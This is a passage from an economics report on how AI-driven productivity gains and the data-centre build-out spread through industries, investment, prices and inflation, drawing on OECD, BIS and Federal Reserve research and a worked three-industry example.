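| Growth within industries | +50.0 | +50.0 |
| Movement of workers | −8.6 | 0 |
| Changes in relative prices | −4.2 | −16.7 |
| Growth of GDP | +37.3 | +33.3 |

If workers stay in their current jobs, the economy produces twice as much software and the same amount of care as before. Households don't want that much software, so its price has to fall a long way before they will buy it all. A care worker's output is now worth twice as much as a software worker's. Moving some people from software to care would therefore raise GDP, even though care has had no productivity growth.

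If workers are free to move, about a sixth of software workers go to care. Households lose some software they hardly value and gain care they value much more, so some of the benefit of better software reaches them as additional care.

The appendix proves the result for any elasticity other than 1, including elasticities above 1, where workers move towards the improving industry. The proof assumes an efficient economy. If markups had kept the software industry too small, workers leaving it could do harm. In most cases, though, retraining programmes that help people leave the industries AI has improved should raise growth, and government efforts to keep them there would usually lower it.

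### What uneven progress has cost so far

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, measured the historical drag on US productivity growth from changes in industries' shares of GDP. They took the productivity growth of 63 industries from 1949 to 2019 and recalculated aggregate growth as if each industry had kept its share of GDP from around 1950. TFP would have grown by 0.81% a year instead of 0.57%, and would have been 18% higher by 2019.

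The drag was largest in 1979–89, at 0.48 points a year, and fell to 0.13 points in 2009–19. The average loss for labour productivity was 0.16 points. An earlier study by William Nordhaus, which covered 1948 to 2001 and used different methods, found losses of 0.27 to 0.89 points.

Uneven progress thus reduced US TFP growth by about 30%, close to the one-third loss in the OECD's scenario 4 and far more than the small effect in the 2026 article. Part of the difference is due to the method. Duernecker and colleagues count every change in industry shares toward the drag, including changes caused by rising incomes. They find that households spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer, regardless of prices. The OECD's model leaves this out, so its Baumol effect comes only from changes in relative prices.

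Productivity gains were also much more uneven across industries in the past than in the OECD's main scenarios. From 1995 to 2007, TFP in computer and electronics manufacturing rose by about 800%, according to the OECD slides, while the industry's share of American value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. In the two-industry formula, such a small fall after a ninefold rise in TFP implies an elasticity of about 0.9. This supports the OECD's flexible scenarios, although the estimate is rough because factories moving abroad also reduced the share.

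Duernecker and colleagues expect a smaller drag in the future, even without AI. Most of the past loss came from the shift from goods to services, and goods now make up only about a fifth of the economy. They also find that households treat fast-improving and slow-improving services as substitutes. If so, the slow-improving services won't come to dominate the economy.

### AI may help industries that have lagged

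The OECD's calculation considers only the gains from AI and leaves out other differences in how fast industries' productivity grows. Some of the industries most exposed to AI have been among the slowest to improve. Duernecker and colleagues report average labour productivity growth of 0.4% a year in legal services, 0.6% in data processing, 0.7% in education and 0.8% in computer systems design, compared with 2% in goods production.

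This matters because a gain is worth more in an industry that has fallen behind. In the two-industry economy, suppose software has already doubled its productivity and care hasn't improved. Doubling software's productivity again adds 30% to GDP, while doubling care's adds 46%, because care now takes up more than half of spending. Here the Baumol effect runs in reverse, making the gain larger than you would calculate from the original spending shares.

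In Kuusi's simulations for Finland, AI likewise raises productivity in services and makes growth more balanced. But some of the services with the slowest productivity growth would gain little. Measured productivity fell in American restaurants and bus and taxi companies over the period, and language models can do little of their work. Faster growth in law and finance would leave them further behind. To find the net effect, a modeller would have to add AI's gains to each industry's existing trend and measure how unequal the totals are.

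Official statistics often miss improvements in the quality of services, so some industries that appear stagnant may have been getting better. For example, a restaurant that hires more cooks to serve better food can look less productive, because statisticians count the extra staff but may not measure the improvement in the food.

### When suppliers improve at different speeds

In the OECD's model, uneven progress changes prices and spending, but each industry's own gain is fixed in advance. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, argue that uneven progress also reduces the gains themselves. A new kind of car may need better software, sensors and batteries. If batteries don't improve, carmakers can't make full use of better software and sensors, and their own innovation slows. For example, carmakers couldn't produce electric cars for the mass market until they had lithium-ion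 batteries.

They tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For each industry and five-year period, they calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance of that growth, which measures how unequal it was. Among industries with the same average supplier growth, doubling the variance was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points lower. This is a large difference, since five-year growth averaged only 1.8 points.

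Progress among suppliers also became more uneven over the period, largely because of computers and electronics. They calculate that this unevenness accounts for essentially all of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity between the 1970s and 2007. They estimate that manufacturing TFP would have grown 0.6 points faster if the ten fastest-growing industries had grown 20% more slowly and the slower half had improved enough to keep the suppliers' average growth the same.

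These results don't prove that unequal suppliers caused the slowdown, because something else, such as a change in technology that affected suppliers and customers at the same time, could produce the same pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for this by using productivity growth in other countries to predict which American suppliers would improve, and got similar estimates. They also found the pattern in patents, with industries filing fewer when the industries they drew ideas from were patenting at very unequal rates. The patent result makes it less likely that the findings come only from changes in input prices, which is the channel in the OECD's model. They still describe their evidence as suggestive.

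In this theory, a better input never slows the industries that buy it, but uneven progress across inputs helps them less than the same average progress spread more evenly. If AI improved only software, carmakers would still benefit, but less than if the same average improvement were spread across software, batteries and tyres.

If they are right, the OECD's small Baumol effect understates the loss from uneven gains, because it includes only the loss from shifting spending. The historical estimates from Duernecker and colleagues have the same limitation. They take each industry's productivity growth as given, so their 0.24 points leave out any growth that bottlenecks prevented. The loss from bottlenecks could come on top of the loss from shifting spending.

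Past bottlenecks also give some reason for optimism. Transistors replaced bulky and fragile vacuum tubes and made progress possible in telephones, radios and computers at once. If AI helped chemists develop better batteries, carmakers could gain far more than the battery industry's sales would lead us to expect. The OECD's model can't produce such a result, because a gain in one industry in the model only makes its products cheaper for the others.

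### Gains that cross borders

The benefits of AI can also go to foreign customers. Suppose foreigners buy 10 billion dollars of the 40 billion dollars of business services sold to final users in the three-industry economy. With the savings on wages alone, the price of these services falls by 1.46%, so foreign buyers save 146 million dollars, about 7% of the total savings. The country's real GDP still rises by 0.8%, because GDP counts output wherever the buyer lives, but its residents' purchasing power rises by 0.74%, because part of the savings goes abroad.

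The opposite happens in a country that imports the services. A Japanese manufacturer can benefit from cheaper American software and design work even if it uses little AI itself, so the low G7 estimates for Italy and Japan may understate how much people there gain. But this depends on foreign suppliers passing their savings on through lower prices. If a few companies dominate the market and keep their prices up, most of the gain stays with their owners and staff.

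Trade should weaken the Baumol effect for a single country as well. When its own households have enough software, the country can sell the rest abroad and import goods that AI has done little to improve. The price of software then falls less, and fewer workers have to leave the software industry. This works only as long as other countries want to buy more. If AI raises productivity in the same services everywhere, there will be no outside buyers for the extra output. Much of the work where productivity grows slowest, such as nursing and building houses, is also hard to import.

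## The BIS model: which industries gain once investment responds

The OECD's economists allow for extra investment by multiplying the rise in TFP by 1.5. This gives one figure for the whole economy, but doesn't show which industries make the new buildings and machines or which benefit most from using them. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) include investment in the model itself. They find that AI raises output in every industry, but that an industry's exposure to AI poorly predicts how much its output grows in the long run.

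### Ten years of faster productivity growth

In the BIS model, households choose how much to consume, save and work. Firms use labour, capital and purchased inputs, and have some power over their prices. The modellers use American input-output tables to set how much each industry sells to consumers, to investors and to other producers. A central bank adjusts its interest rate in response to inflation.

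In the model, AI raises TFP growth for ten years and leaves productivity permanently higher. Aldasoro and colleagues divide the gain among industries using Felten, Raj and Seamans' ability-based scores of AI exposure, which they put on a scale from 0 to 10. Finance and insurance scores among the highest, and farming and transport score lowest.

GDP ends up 35% higher in the long run, according to Elfsbacka-Schmöller's *Discussion* (2024) of the model. That is a large gain even under optimistic assumptions about productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a range of 1–1.5% from earlier work. If AI added 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth, TFP would be 16% higher after a decade, and applying the OECD's factor of 1.5 would give a GDP gain of about 25%. The remaining ten percentage points would have to come from something else, such as savings on purchased inputs, which also raised the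 OECD's total.

The path of inflation depends on whether people expect the gains. If they don't, supply grows faster than demand at first, so inflation falls and the central bank cuts its interest rate. Later, higher incomes and more investment push inflation up, and the interest rate rises above its starting level. If people do expect the gains, they spend more before productivity has risen much. Inflation then rises immediately, and investment takes longer to pick up because households consume more and save less.

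In *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), the BIS considers the unforeseen case more likely, because earlier general-purpose technologies lowered inflation at first. The current data-centre boom fits neither case well, because the companies building the centres clearly expect large gains yet are investing now.

### Why exposure is a poor guide

Exposure can't explain much if it hardly differs between industries. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) charts the exposure scores of American industries, which all lie between 5.0 and 6.4. Finance scores highest and agriculture lowest, but finance is at most 28% more exposed. On the OECD's task-based scores, finance is several times as exposed as agriculture. Aldasoro and colleagues acknowledge that their index varies little, so their main simulation is close to one in which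 every industry gains equally. Exposure would probably matter more with task-based scores.

But the index is only part of the explanation. In their working paper, also called *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), the BIS economists write that total demand, relative prices and input costs matter much more than the initial boost. The three-industry economy shows how this can be true even when exposure varies a lot.

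Suppose manufacturing makes all the capital goods, all profits are a return on capital, and firms keep investing until capital earns its old rate of return. Buyers spend fixed shares of their budgets, as in the Cobb-Douglas benchmark. With the same savings on exposed wages as before, output rises by these percentages:

| | Business services | Manufacturing | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the industry's own saving | 1.24 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
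| Adding cheaper purchased inputs | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Adding investment | 1.78 | 1.21 | 1.03 |

Business services has a direct saving nearly seven times as large as manufacturing's, but its output grows only one and a half times as much. Machines have become cheaper relative to wages, so every industry buys more of them from manufacturers. Manufacturers also use more machines and more of one another's materials per dollar of sales than the other two industries do, so each fall in the price of manufactured goods lowers their own costs again. GDP rises by 1.2% in the long run instead of 0.8%.

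A newer BIS simulation covers 70 countries and assumes that AI adds 0.5% a year to American TFP for a decade. In the *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 121*, manufacturing and construction appear to gain the most value added in the long run and education the least, even though construction is one of the industries least exposed to AI and education one of the most. This fits an explanation based on demand for capital goods, although the BIS economists describe the cause only in more general terms.

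### A Domar weight has two parts

Ho and colleagues show exactly how investment changes the timing. In the year of a productivity gain, GDP rises by the gain times the industry's Domar weight, as in Hulten's theorem. People consume part of the extra output and invest the rest, which lets them consume more later. Ho and colleagues prove that

Domar weight = effect on consumption now + discounted effect on later consumption,

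where both effects are shares of GDP per unit of productivity gain.

If an industry with a weight of 0.10 is 1% more productive for a single year, GDP rises by 0.1%. If the industry resembles construction, 93% of its weight is in the second term, so consumption rises by only 0.007% of GDP that year. The other 0.093% goes into buildings, which allow more consumption in later years, with a present value of 0.093% of GDP. If the industry resembles food and accommodation, people consume 90% of the gain at once and little remains the year after.

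Once the year of the gain is over, it affects GDP only through capital:

percentage change in later GDP = capital's share of income × percentage change in capital services,

where capital services are what firms get from using their buildings and machines for a year. In the three-industry economy, capital earns 36% of income, so a gain that leaves firms with 0.1% more capital services raises later GDP by 0.036%. Workers may change industries in the meantime, and firms may change suppliers. In an efficient economy these moves have no first-order effect, for the same reason as in Hulten's original theorem.

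Calculating an industry's Domar weight requires sales data, but splitting the weight into its two parts also requires data on capital shares and on which industries supply capital goods to which others (the investment network).

The American investment network differs greatly from the network of purchased inputs. Wholesale and retail trade supplies up to 18% of the inputs that goods-producing industries purchase, but it matters much less as a supplier of capital goods. Construction supplies 80% of the capital goods that the real estate industry buys. A gain in wholesale and retail therefore has a large immediate effect, but it fades sooner than the effect of a gain in construction. Domar weights become less useful for identifying which industries matter for GDP as the time horizon lengthens.

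### The check against American data

Ho and colleagues also tested this pattern without relying on their model. They measured how GDP growth in the same year and in later years varied with each industry's TFP growth. Gains in construction had persistent effects, gains in wholesale and retail had large effects that faded sooner, and gains in food and accommodation affected GDP growth only in the same year. Goods-producing industries make up less than a third of the economy. Their effect was smaller than that of services at first, but their cumulative effect over three years was larger.

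In most industries, one year's TFP growth is hardly related to the next year's, so the lasting effects don't simply reflect a run of good years. But the test assumes that an industry's TFP growth is unrelated to anything else that moves GDP. This is questionable for construction, because a fall in interest rates could raise measured productivity by keeping building crews busier, and also stimulate the rest of the economy over the following years.

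They also applied the model to two recent events, treating each as an equivalent fall in productivity. The American tariff increases of 2025 and 2026 fell mostly on goods industries with large later effects, so the model gives a lasting loss. The recent rise in oil prices affected industries whose effects are mostly immediate, so the loss in the model fades within a year.

### Consumer goods or capital goods?

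One result in the BIS working paper seems to contradict this. For the same rise in aggregate productivity, output grows twice as much when AI improves industries that make consumer goods as when it improves industries that make capital goods.

The three-industry economy gives the opposite answer. Here each industry in turn receives a permanent gain just large enough to raise GDP by 1% before investment responds:

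| Industry that improves | GDP gain at first | GDP gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Business services | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Manufacturing | 1.0% | 2.2% |

When manufactured goods get cheaper, so do machines, which leads every industry to invest more. Cheaper care makes households better off but doesn't lower the price of machines, so firms have no reason to buy more of them.

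The BIS economists attribute their result to second-round effects through links between industries. The consumer industries in their model presumably sell a good deal to other producers, whereas care sells them nothing. But that alone is unlikely to reverse the ranking, since business services sells more to producers than to final users and still comes second to manufacturing. In the BIS model, firms also set their own prices and spending shares can change, and either could matter. Capital goods come out ahead in Ho and colleagues' data, at least over three years. A government that wants to know where AI would raise GDP most shouldn't rely on the BIS ranking until someone explains the difference.

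The distinction matters for AI because some highly exposed services are a form of investment. When an engineering firm designs a factory or a consultancy writes software for a bank, statisticians count much of the work as capital spending. Fernández-Villaverde, Matthes and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Macroeconomic Effects of Production Networks* that construction, machinery, motor vehicles, and professional and technical services together make up nearly 70% of American investment.

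The BIS model covers 37 industries. Economists normally solve such models by replacing the equations with straight-line versions that are accurate only near the starting point, but this one was solved with neural networks, which avoided that approximation. With the approximation, construction and vehicles had the greatest influence on total investment. In the more accurate solution, their influence was much smaller and professional and technical services came first, with an effect on investment about three times as large as the approximate methods had given.

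The straight-line approximation overstates how quickly construction and machinery can expand. Builders and machine makers need capital too, so when it is scarce, extra workers add little output. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fed in estimates of productivity changes from 2008 to 2018, the approximation wrongly put output more than 30% above its 2007 level by 2010. The neural-network solution came much closer to the slow recovery in the data. Even so, output in their model is two and a half times as volatile as in reality, so the ranking of industries is still uncertain.

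Ho and colleagues also avoid the approximation, but by choosing a rule for how investment adds to capital that lets them solve their equations exactly. The 93% figure for construction depends on this rule, though their theorem doesn't.

### An Australian model with a 30% gain

Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, find a much larger role for investment. Their model of Australia has 45 industries and 97 occupations, and each occupation consists of many tasks. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment and AI without a worker. Lennox and Dixon draw the productivity of each AI method at random for every task, with higher average draws in occupations that an Australian government agency rates as more exposed to AI. Firms' choices then determine how many tasks are automated.

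In the long run, which Lennox and Dixon take to be about two decades, real GDP rises by 29.8%. About a third of this comes directly from doing tasks more efficiently, and the rest comes from additional capital and from workers and capital moving to better uses. Firms use AI to assist workers on 46.7% of the tasks that people do now and automate another 9.1%.

The OECD's factor would turn a direct gain of about 10% into a GDP gain of about 15%. Much of the rise beyond that probably comes from automation, because automating a task replaces a worker with equipment. The model also holds the rate of return on capital fixed, so a shortage of savings can't limit investment. That may be reasonable for Australia alone, but if every country automated at once, they would compete for the same savings and machines. Real consumption, which Lennox and Dixon treat as the measure of welfare, rises by only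 16.2%, because the country has to keep paying for the equipment.

The direct gain alone is about fifteen times Acemoglu's 0.66%, so investment isn't the main reason this estimate is so much higher than his. The two estimates differ far more in how much work AI will reach than in how much it will save on each task. In Acemoglu's estimate, firms use AI for 4.6% of all work. Here they use it for 56% of tasks, about twelve times as much. Some of that difference is due to the longer period, and some to the assumption that exposure scores show what firms will eventually do.

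Lennox and Dixon find that the result depends heavily on how unequal the gains are across tasks. They use a Fréchet distribution, whose parameter α controls how common very large values are. With α = 7, 0.8% of draws are more than twice the distribution's baseline value, and with α = 3, about 12% are. Lowering α from 7 to 3 roughly doubles the GDP gain, a much larger effect than changing the usual elasticities of substitution. An exposure score gives one average for an occupation, so a forecaster can't use it to determine which α is right.

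### Cheaper customers

Amplification can also come from outside both the input-output table and the investment network. In *The macroeconomic implications of the Gen-AI economy*, Guerron Quintana, Mikami and Nosal (2024) model an economy in which firms have to find customers. A producer can sell only to retailers on its customer list, which it builds through marketing. Retailers also pay to search for suppliers. One sector provides both the marketing and the search services, and AI makes it more productive. This sector includes legal services and data processing and accounts for less than 10% of output.

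An 11% gain in the sector raises GDP by about 7% over ten years and 9% in the long run. The 7% isn't a prediction, because Guerron Quintana and colleagues chose the size of the productivity gain to match a forecast by Goldman Sachs. The useful part is the comparison between versions of the model:

| Version of the model | Long-run rise in GDP |
|---|---|
| Purchased inputs and customer lists | About 9% |
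| Purchased inputs only | About 4% |
| Neither | 0.3% |

Purchased inputs contribute little at first. In the version without customer lists, total output initially rises 14% as much as the AI sector's own output, not much more than expected from the sector's share of the economy. With customer lists but no purchased inputs, total output rises 90% as much.

The size of the customer effect is hard to believe without more evidence. In the model, a producer's share of new retailers depends on how much marketing it does compared with everyone else, so if all producers double their marketing, none gains an advantage. The benefit to the economy seems to come mostly from cheaper search. Guerron Quintana and colleagues set marketing at 7% of sales and wholesale markups at 10%, but neither figure measures how many worthwhile deals never happen because buyers can't find sellers. Evidence that AI speeds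 up customer service agents doesn't measure this either.

### Where the jobs go

In the customer model, employment falls by 4% in the AI sector and rises by about 2% in the other two. With purchased inputs alone, almost no workers change sector because production is Cobb-Douglas, as in the three-industry economy.

When spending shares can change, output and employment often move in opposite directions. In the 2024 BIS model, the industries whose output grows most also have the largest falls in prices and in hours worked. In the 70-country simulation, which holds total employment fixed, workers move into construction and health care and out of mining and agriculture. Exposure doesn't predict these moves well either, since agriculture loses workers despite being the least exposed industry, and health care, which is more exposed than most, gains them.

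In the past, too, productivity gains in some industries have added jobs in others. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (2018), David Autor and Anna Salomons studied four decades of industry data from several rich countries. To separate new technology from local events, they used the part of each industry's TFP growth that was common across countries. Industries that became more productive cut employment, but growth in the industries that bought from them and in total demand made up for the lost jobs. Labour's share of income didn't recover in the same way.

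This pattern supports the BIS economists' focus on demand and links between industries. It is weaker evidence about AI because earlier gains were concentrated in industries such as manufacturing, while services could take on more workers. If AI improves most services at once, displaced office workers will have fewer industries to move to. Lennox and Dixon leave out unemployment by assuming that everyone finds work. In their simulation, clerical, administrative and sales occupations shrink and most manual occupations grow. The larger change is within occupations, where the reallocation of tasks is equivalent to about two-thirds of the work people do now.

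### When the recipes change

All these models fix which inputs each industry buys, even when the amounts can vary. Suppose a clinic buys no AI services today and sends its doctors' dictation to a typing agency. If it starts using AI to write its notes, it adds one supplier and drops another. The production functions in these models allow it to buy more or less from an existing supplier, but they can't add a supplier where the input-output table has a zero.

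Daron Acemoglu and Pablo Azar drop this restriction in *Endogenous Production Networks* (2020). In their model, each industry chooses which other products to use, and each combination has its own productivity. When an input becomes cheaper, methods that rely on it become worthwhile, which then makes their products cheaper for other industries. A new product also doubles the number of combinations an industry can choose from. Ten available inputs allow 1,024 combinations, and eleven allow 2,048. Most combinations may be useless, but firms need only one that is better than their current method.

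When the price of AI falls slightly, new production methods add little to GDP, because the firms that switch were almost indifferent between the old method and the new one. A very large fall also leads firms to switch that would never have considered it before, so a model that fixes which inputs each firm uses can seriously understate the gain.

Real networks change slowly but steadily. Liu and Lin found that the error from using an old input-output table grows roughly with the square root of the table's age. The latest table predicts who supplies whom better than an average of the last five, so the changes don't tend to reverse. For a ten-year forecast, a country's own table is only slightly better than the tables of the five most similar countries. It misplaces 21% of the supply pattern, compared with 25% for theirs.

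These figures cover the years up to 2020, before generative AI, and they leave out one kind of change that AI could well cause. Liu and Lin remove anything that affects all buyers or all sellers of a product in the same proportion. Their measure would not change if every industry doubled its spending on AI services, but it would if banks adopted AI quickly and builders slowly.

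## The data-centre build-out: AI as a buyer from other industries

The computers that run AI have to be built before businesses can use it. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which are large buildings full of servers, and on the power and cooling they need. At this stage, AI affects other industries through these purchases. The orders go upstream to chipmakers, builders, power companies and makers of electrical equipment, and would do so even if AI saved no labour.

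### Ten billion dollars of orders

Suppose a technology company in the three-industry economy orders an extra 10 billion dollars of servers from manufacturers. The company counts as a final user because it will keep the servers for years, so the purchase is investment. Multiplying the manufacturing column of the Leontief inverse (0.328, 1.475, 0) by ten gives the extra output. Each industry's wages and profits per dollar of sales then give the extra income, in billions:

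| | Output | Wages | Profits | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business services | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Manufacturing | 14.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, before rounding | 18.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 10.0 |

A 10 billion order for manufactured goods raises manufacturers' output by 14.8 billion, because they also make parts and materials for one another and supplies for business services. GDP rises by 10 billion, the same amount as the order.

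As with households' extra demand for care, GDP rises by the full amount only if idle workers and machines can fill the order, and otherwise it hardly changes.

### Multipliers on sales and jobs

The company's order generates 18 billion dollars of sales, a multiplier of 1.8, but like any total of sales, that figure counts parts more than once. The multiplier on GDP is 1.0, and even that requires spare capacity.

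Job multipliers can be even more misleading, since a project can have a high multiplier simply because it employs few people directly. If a year's work costs $100,000, the $5.7 billion in wages pays for about 57,000 years of work. The manufacturers who fill the order directly account for 25,000 of these, so the job multiplier is 2.3. If manufacturers replaced half their staff with machines, the same order would create only 38,000 years of work, but the multiplier would rise to 3.0 because direct jobs would fall by a larger share than total jobs.

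These are also years of work rather than permanent jobs, and most of the work ends when the company stops ordering. If the workers would otherwise have had jobs elsewhere, the order creates no extra employment.

### Spending that goes abroad

Much of the equipment in American data centres comes from other countries. When a company imports a server, statisticians add its price to GDP as investment and subtract it again as an import, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged.

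If the company in the example buys 6 billion worth of its servers abroad, domestic manufacturers get only 4 billion in orders and GDP rises by 4 billion. If those manufacturers also import half of what they buy from other manufacturers, GDP rises by only 3.3 billion. A Leontief inverse calculated from total purchases, including imports, would leave out this second loss, so modellers need a table that separates domestic inputs from imported ones.

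### American investment in 2025 and 2026

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), collects public data on the build-out. Private spending on data-centre construction rose from an annual rate of $9 billion in January 2021 to $59 billion in May 2026. The equipment costs far more than the buildings. Business investment in computers and related equipment rose from an annual rate of $155 billion at the end of 2023 to $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though these figures include ordinary office computers.

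Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft and the other large investors reached $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure two years earlier. This total overstates data-centre spending because it includes other assets, such as Amazon's warehouses. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Soto and colleagues add up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. The Federal Reserve data published with the note give these contributions to annualised GDP growth, in percentage points:

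| Quarter | Investment | Net exports of computers and parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025, second | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025, third | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025, fourth | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026, first | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

On average, investment added 0.87 points and trade subtracted 0.31. Trade offset about two-thirds of the contribution from computers alone. Software made up 40% of the investment contribution, but that category covers all business software, including payroll systems that have nothing to do with AI. Without software, the average net contribution falls from 0.56 points to 0.21.

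In *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, O'Trakoun (2026) cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment added 0.97 points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Soto and colleagues' figures for the same quarters average 0.81 points before the trade adjustment and 0.64 after. Such estimates depend heavily on which spending counts as AI and how much of it went to imports.

AI developers' sales are also growing quickly. According to Carollo and colleagues, companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Their share of the industry's value added is probably smaller, because they buy so much computing power. If a developer sells 10 billion dollars of AI services and pays cloud companies 7 billion, its value added is at most 3 billion.

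### When suppliers run short

In the Leontief price equation, prices stay the same however much customers buy. In 2026, however, many of the things that data centres need rose in price at record rates. O'Trakoun reports these increases in American producer prices:

| Product | Rise over a year | Highest since records began in |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components (April) | 26.0% | 1984 |
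| Computers and related equipment (February) | 7.8% | 1995 |
| Application software (May) | 8.5% | 1998 |
| Engineering services for power and utility projects (May) | 7.3% | 2009 |

American production of semiconductors and other electronic components rose by 13% in the year to April, while their price rose twice as much. If factories had had spare capacity, we would expect the extra demand to have raised output more and prices less. The pattern therefore suggests a shortage of capacity, although tariffs or more expensive energy may also have raised some prices.

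The shortage is especially severe in memory chips, where two Korean companies make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Korean export prices for DRAM rose by 28% in the year to May 2026, and the prices of some products rose far more. JPMorgan Chase estimates that some memory chips will cost up to five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024 (Rugaber, 2026, *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat as consumers pay more*).

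Once suppliers run short, the build-out also raises costs for their other customers, who pass the increases downstream. Suppose full factories allow manufacturers in the three-industry economy to raise their profits by 2% of sales, or 4 billion dollars. The manufacturing row of the Leontief inverse gives price rises of 3.0% for manufactured goods, 0.6% for care and 0.3% for business services. Final users pay 1.6% more overall, and about a fifth of that increase comes through the prices of services and care.

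Domestic manufacturers gain the 4 billion that their customers lose, so the higher prices don't by themselves make the country poorer. When the scarce product is Korean memory, the extra profits go abroad and American buyers are worse off.

### Who goes without

Data centres compete with households for memory chips. In June 2026 Apple blamed memory prices when it raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15% to 25%. Microsoft gave the same reason when it announced a $100 increase for its Xbox console, according to PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*.

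Data-centre construction also draws workers and equipment away from other building projects because its profit margins are more than twice as high, according to Goldman Sachs economists cited by Axios. The economists estimate that heavy borrowing for AI has had much less effect so far, raising other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and reducing their investment by perhaps $10 billion.

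Housing investment has fallen as a share of GDP while data-centre investment has grown. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026), the Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay notes that total private investment has stayed at roughly the same share of GDP since 2018. This is consistent with data centres crowding out housing but doesn't prove it, because interest rates were already high due to inflation and homebuilding might well have declined without AI.

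The three-industry economy shows why resources can't easily move to the industries receiving more orders. Making 10 billion dollars of manufactured goods takes 5.7 billion of labour and 4.3 billion of capital. Cutting spending on care by 10 billion would free 6.9 billion of labour but only 3.1 billion of capital. Even if every care worker could retrain immediately, manufacturers would have too few machines, and the buildings freed up, such as nursing homes, are poorly suited to making chips.

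The boom also increases demand through stock-market wealth, which the Leontief calculation leaves out. Shares in technology companies have risen sharply, so shareholders feel richer and spend more. McKay estimates that this extra wealth adds about 0.5% to 1% of GDP to consumption each year. Overall, McKay judges that AI has so far increased demand by more than it has increased what the economy can produce.

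### How much has AI added to inflation?

Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, estimate that AI added about 0.4 percentage points to American core inflation in the year to July 2026. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.3%.

They look at one category, video and information-processing equipment, which has a weight of 2.4% in the core price index. Its prices rose by 12.2% over the year, after falling by an average of 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019. The difference is 18.7 points, and

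2.4% × 18.7 = 0.45 percentage points.

This calculation attributes the whole swing in prices to AI. Mehrotra and Waugh have a good reason not to blame tariffs, because most of these products were exempt from them. But prices might have stopped falling anyway. If they would have stayed flat without AI, its contribution would be at most 0.29 points. On the other hand, the calculation omits products in other categories that contain chips, such as cars.

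The calculation also holds all other prices fixed. A household that pays $300 more for a laptop has $300 less for everything else, which may keep other prices down. Whether overall inflation rises therefore depends partly on total spending, which the central bank influences.

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, combines data on AI patents, investment, capital and data centres into a quarterly index, then estimates how much of the movement in inflation is associated with the index after allowing for other influences. By this estimate, AI contributed an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year to inflation from 2007 to 2025, and more in recent years.

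The result depends on how Abo-Zaid measures AI. A measure of AI capital alone gives nearly 1 point, while patents have no significant effect. It is also hard to know whether AI caused the inflation, because strong demand can raise both investment and prices. Abo-Zaid projects that AI could raise inflation by 1 point or more over the next decade. That would require the Federal Reserve to tolerate inflation well above its 2% target for years, which seems unlikely.

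Abo-Zaid also finds that producer prices rose 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster after 2022 in American industries more exposed to AI. This may reflect the cost of adopting AI, but many of these industries provide services whose prices could have risen for other reasons. A European study that Abo-Zaid cites instead found lower producer-price inflation in industries that used more AI.

Other forecasts for 2026 vary widely. TD Economics' *US Inflation Crosscurrents* puts AI's contribution to core inflation at 0.7–0.8 percentage points. According to 杨's Chinese news article *AI加剧美国通胀？*, Goldman Sachs put it at just over 0.2 points and expected it to reach 0.5 by the end of the year. Goldman expected most of the increase to come through the price index for software and accessories.

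That index has serious problems. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) explain that the government used it to measure software prices even though it included flash drives and the spending category contains no physical accessories. The index also makes no explicit adjustment for quality, so if a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its price, the whole increase can count as inflation. Horwich reports that flash drives and similar storage may have caused about a quarter of the rise in the index between November 2025 and March 2026.

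The government planned to remove storage from the index starting with the August 2026 data. KPMG (2026) expected that month's changes to the price statistics to lower measured annual inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, a large correction compared with most estimates of AI's effect.

Electricity has affected national inflation less so far, but its effect could last longer. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (2026) uses a detailed model of American power plants and data centres. It estimates that demand from data centres will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to consumer price inflation in 2030, and nearly twice as much if wind and solar power grow more slowly than expected.

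### Building and using in the national accounts

Building data centres and using AI can both raise GDP, but they do so in different ways. The table compares the order for 10 billion dollars of servers, filled by idle workers and machines, with the earlier case in which firms save 27% of wages on the work where they use AI:

| Change in | Order for servers | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +4.0% | +0.8% |
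| Labour | +3.5% | 0 |
| Capital in use | +4.8% | 0 |
| Total factor productivity | 0 | +0.8% |

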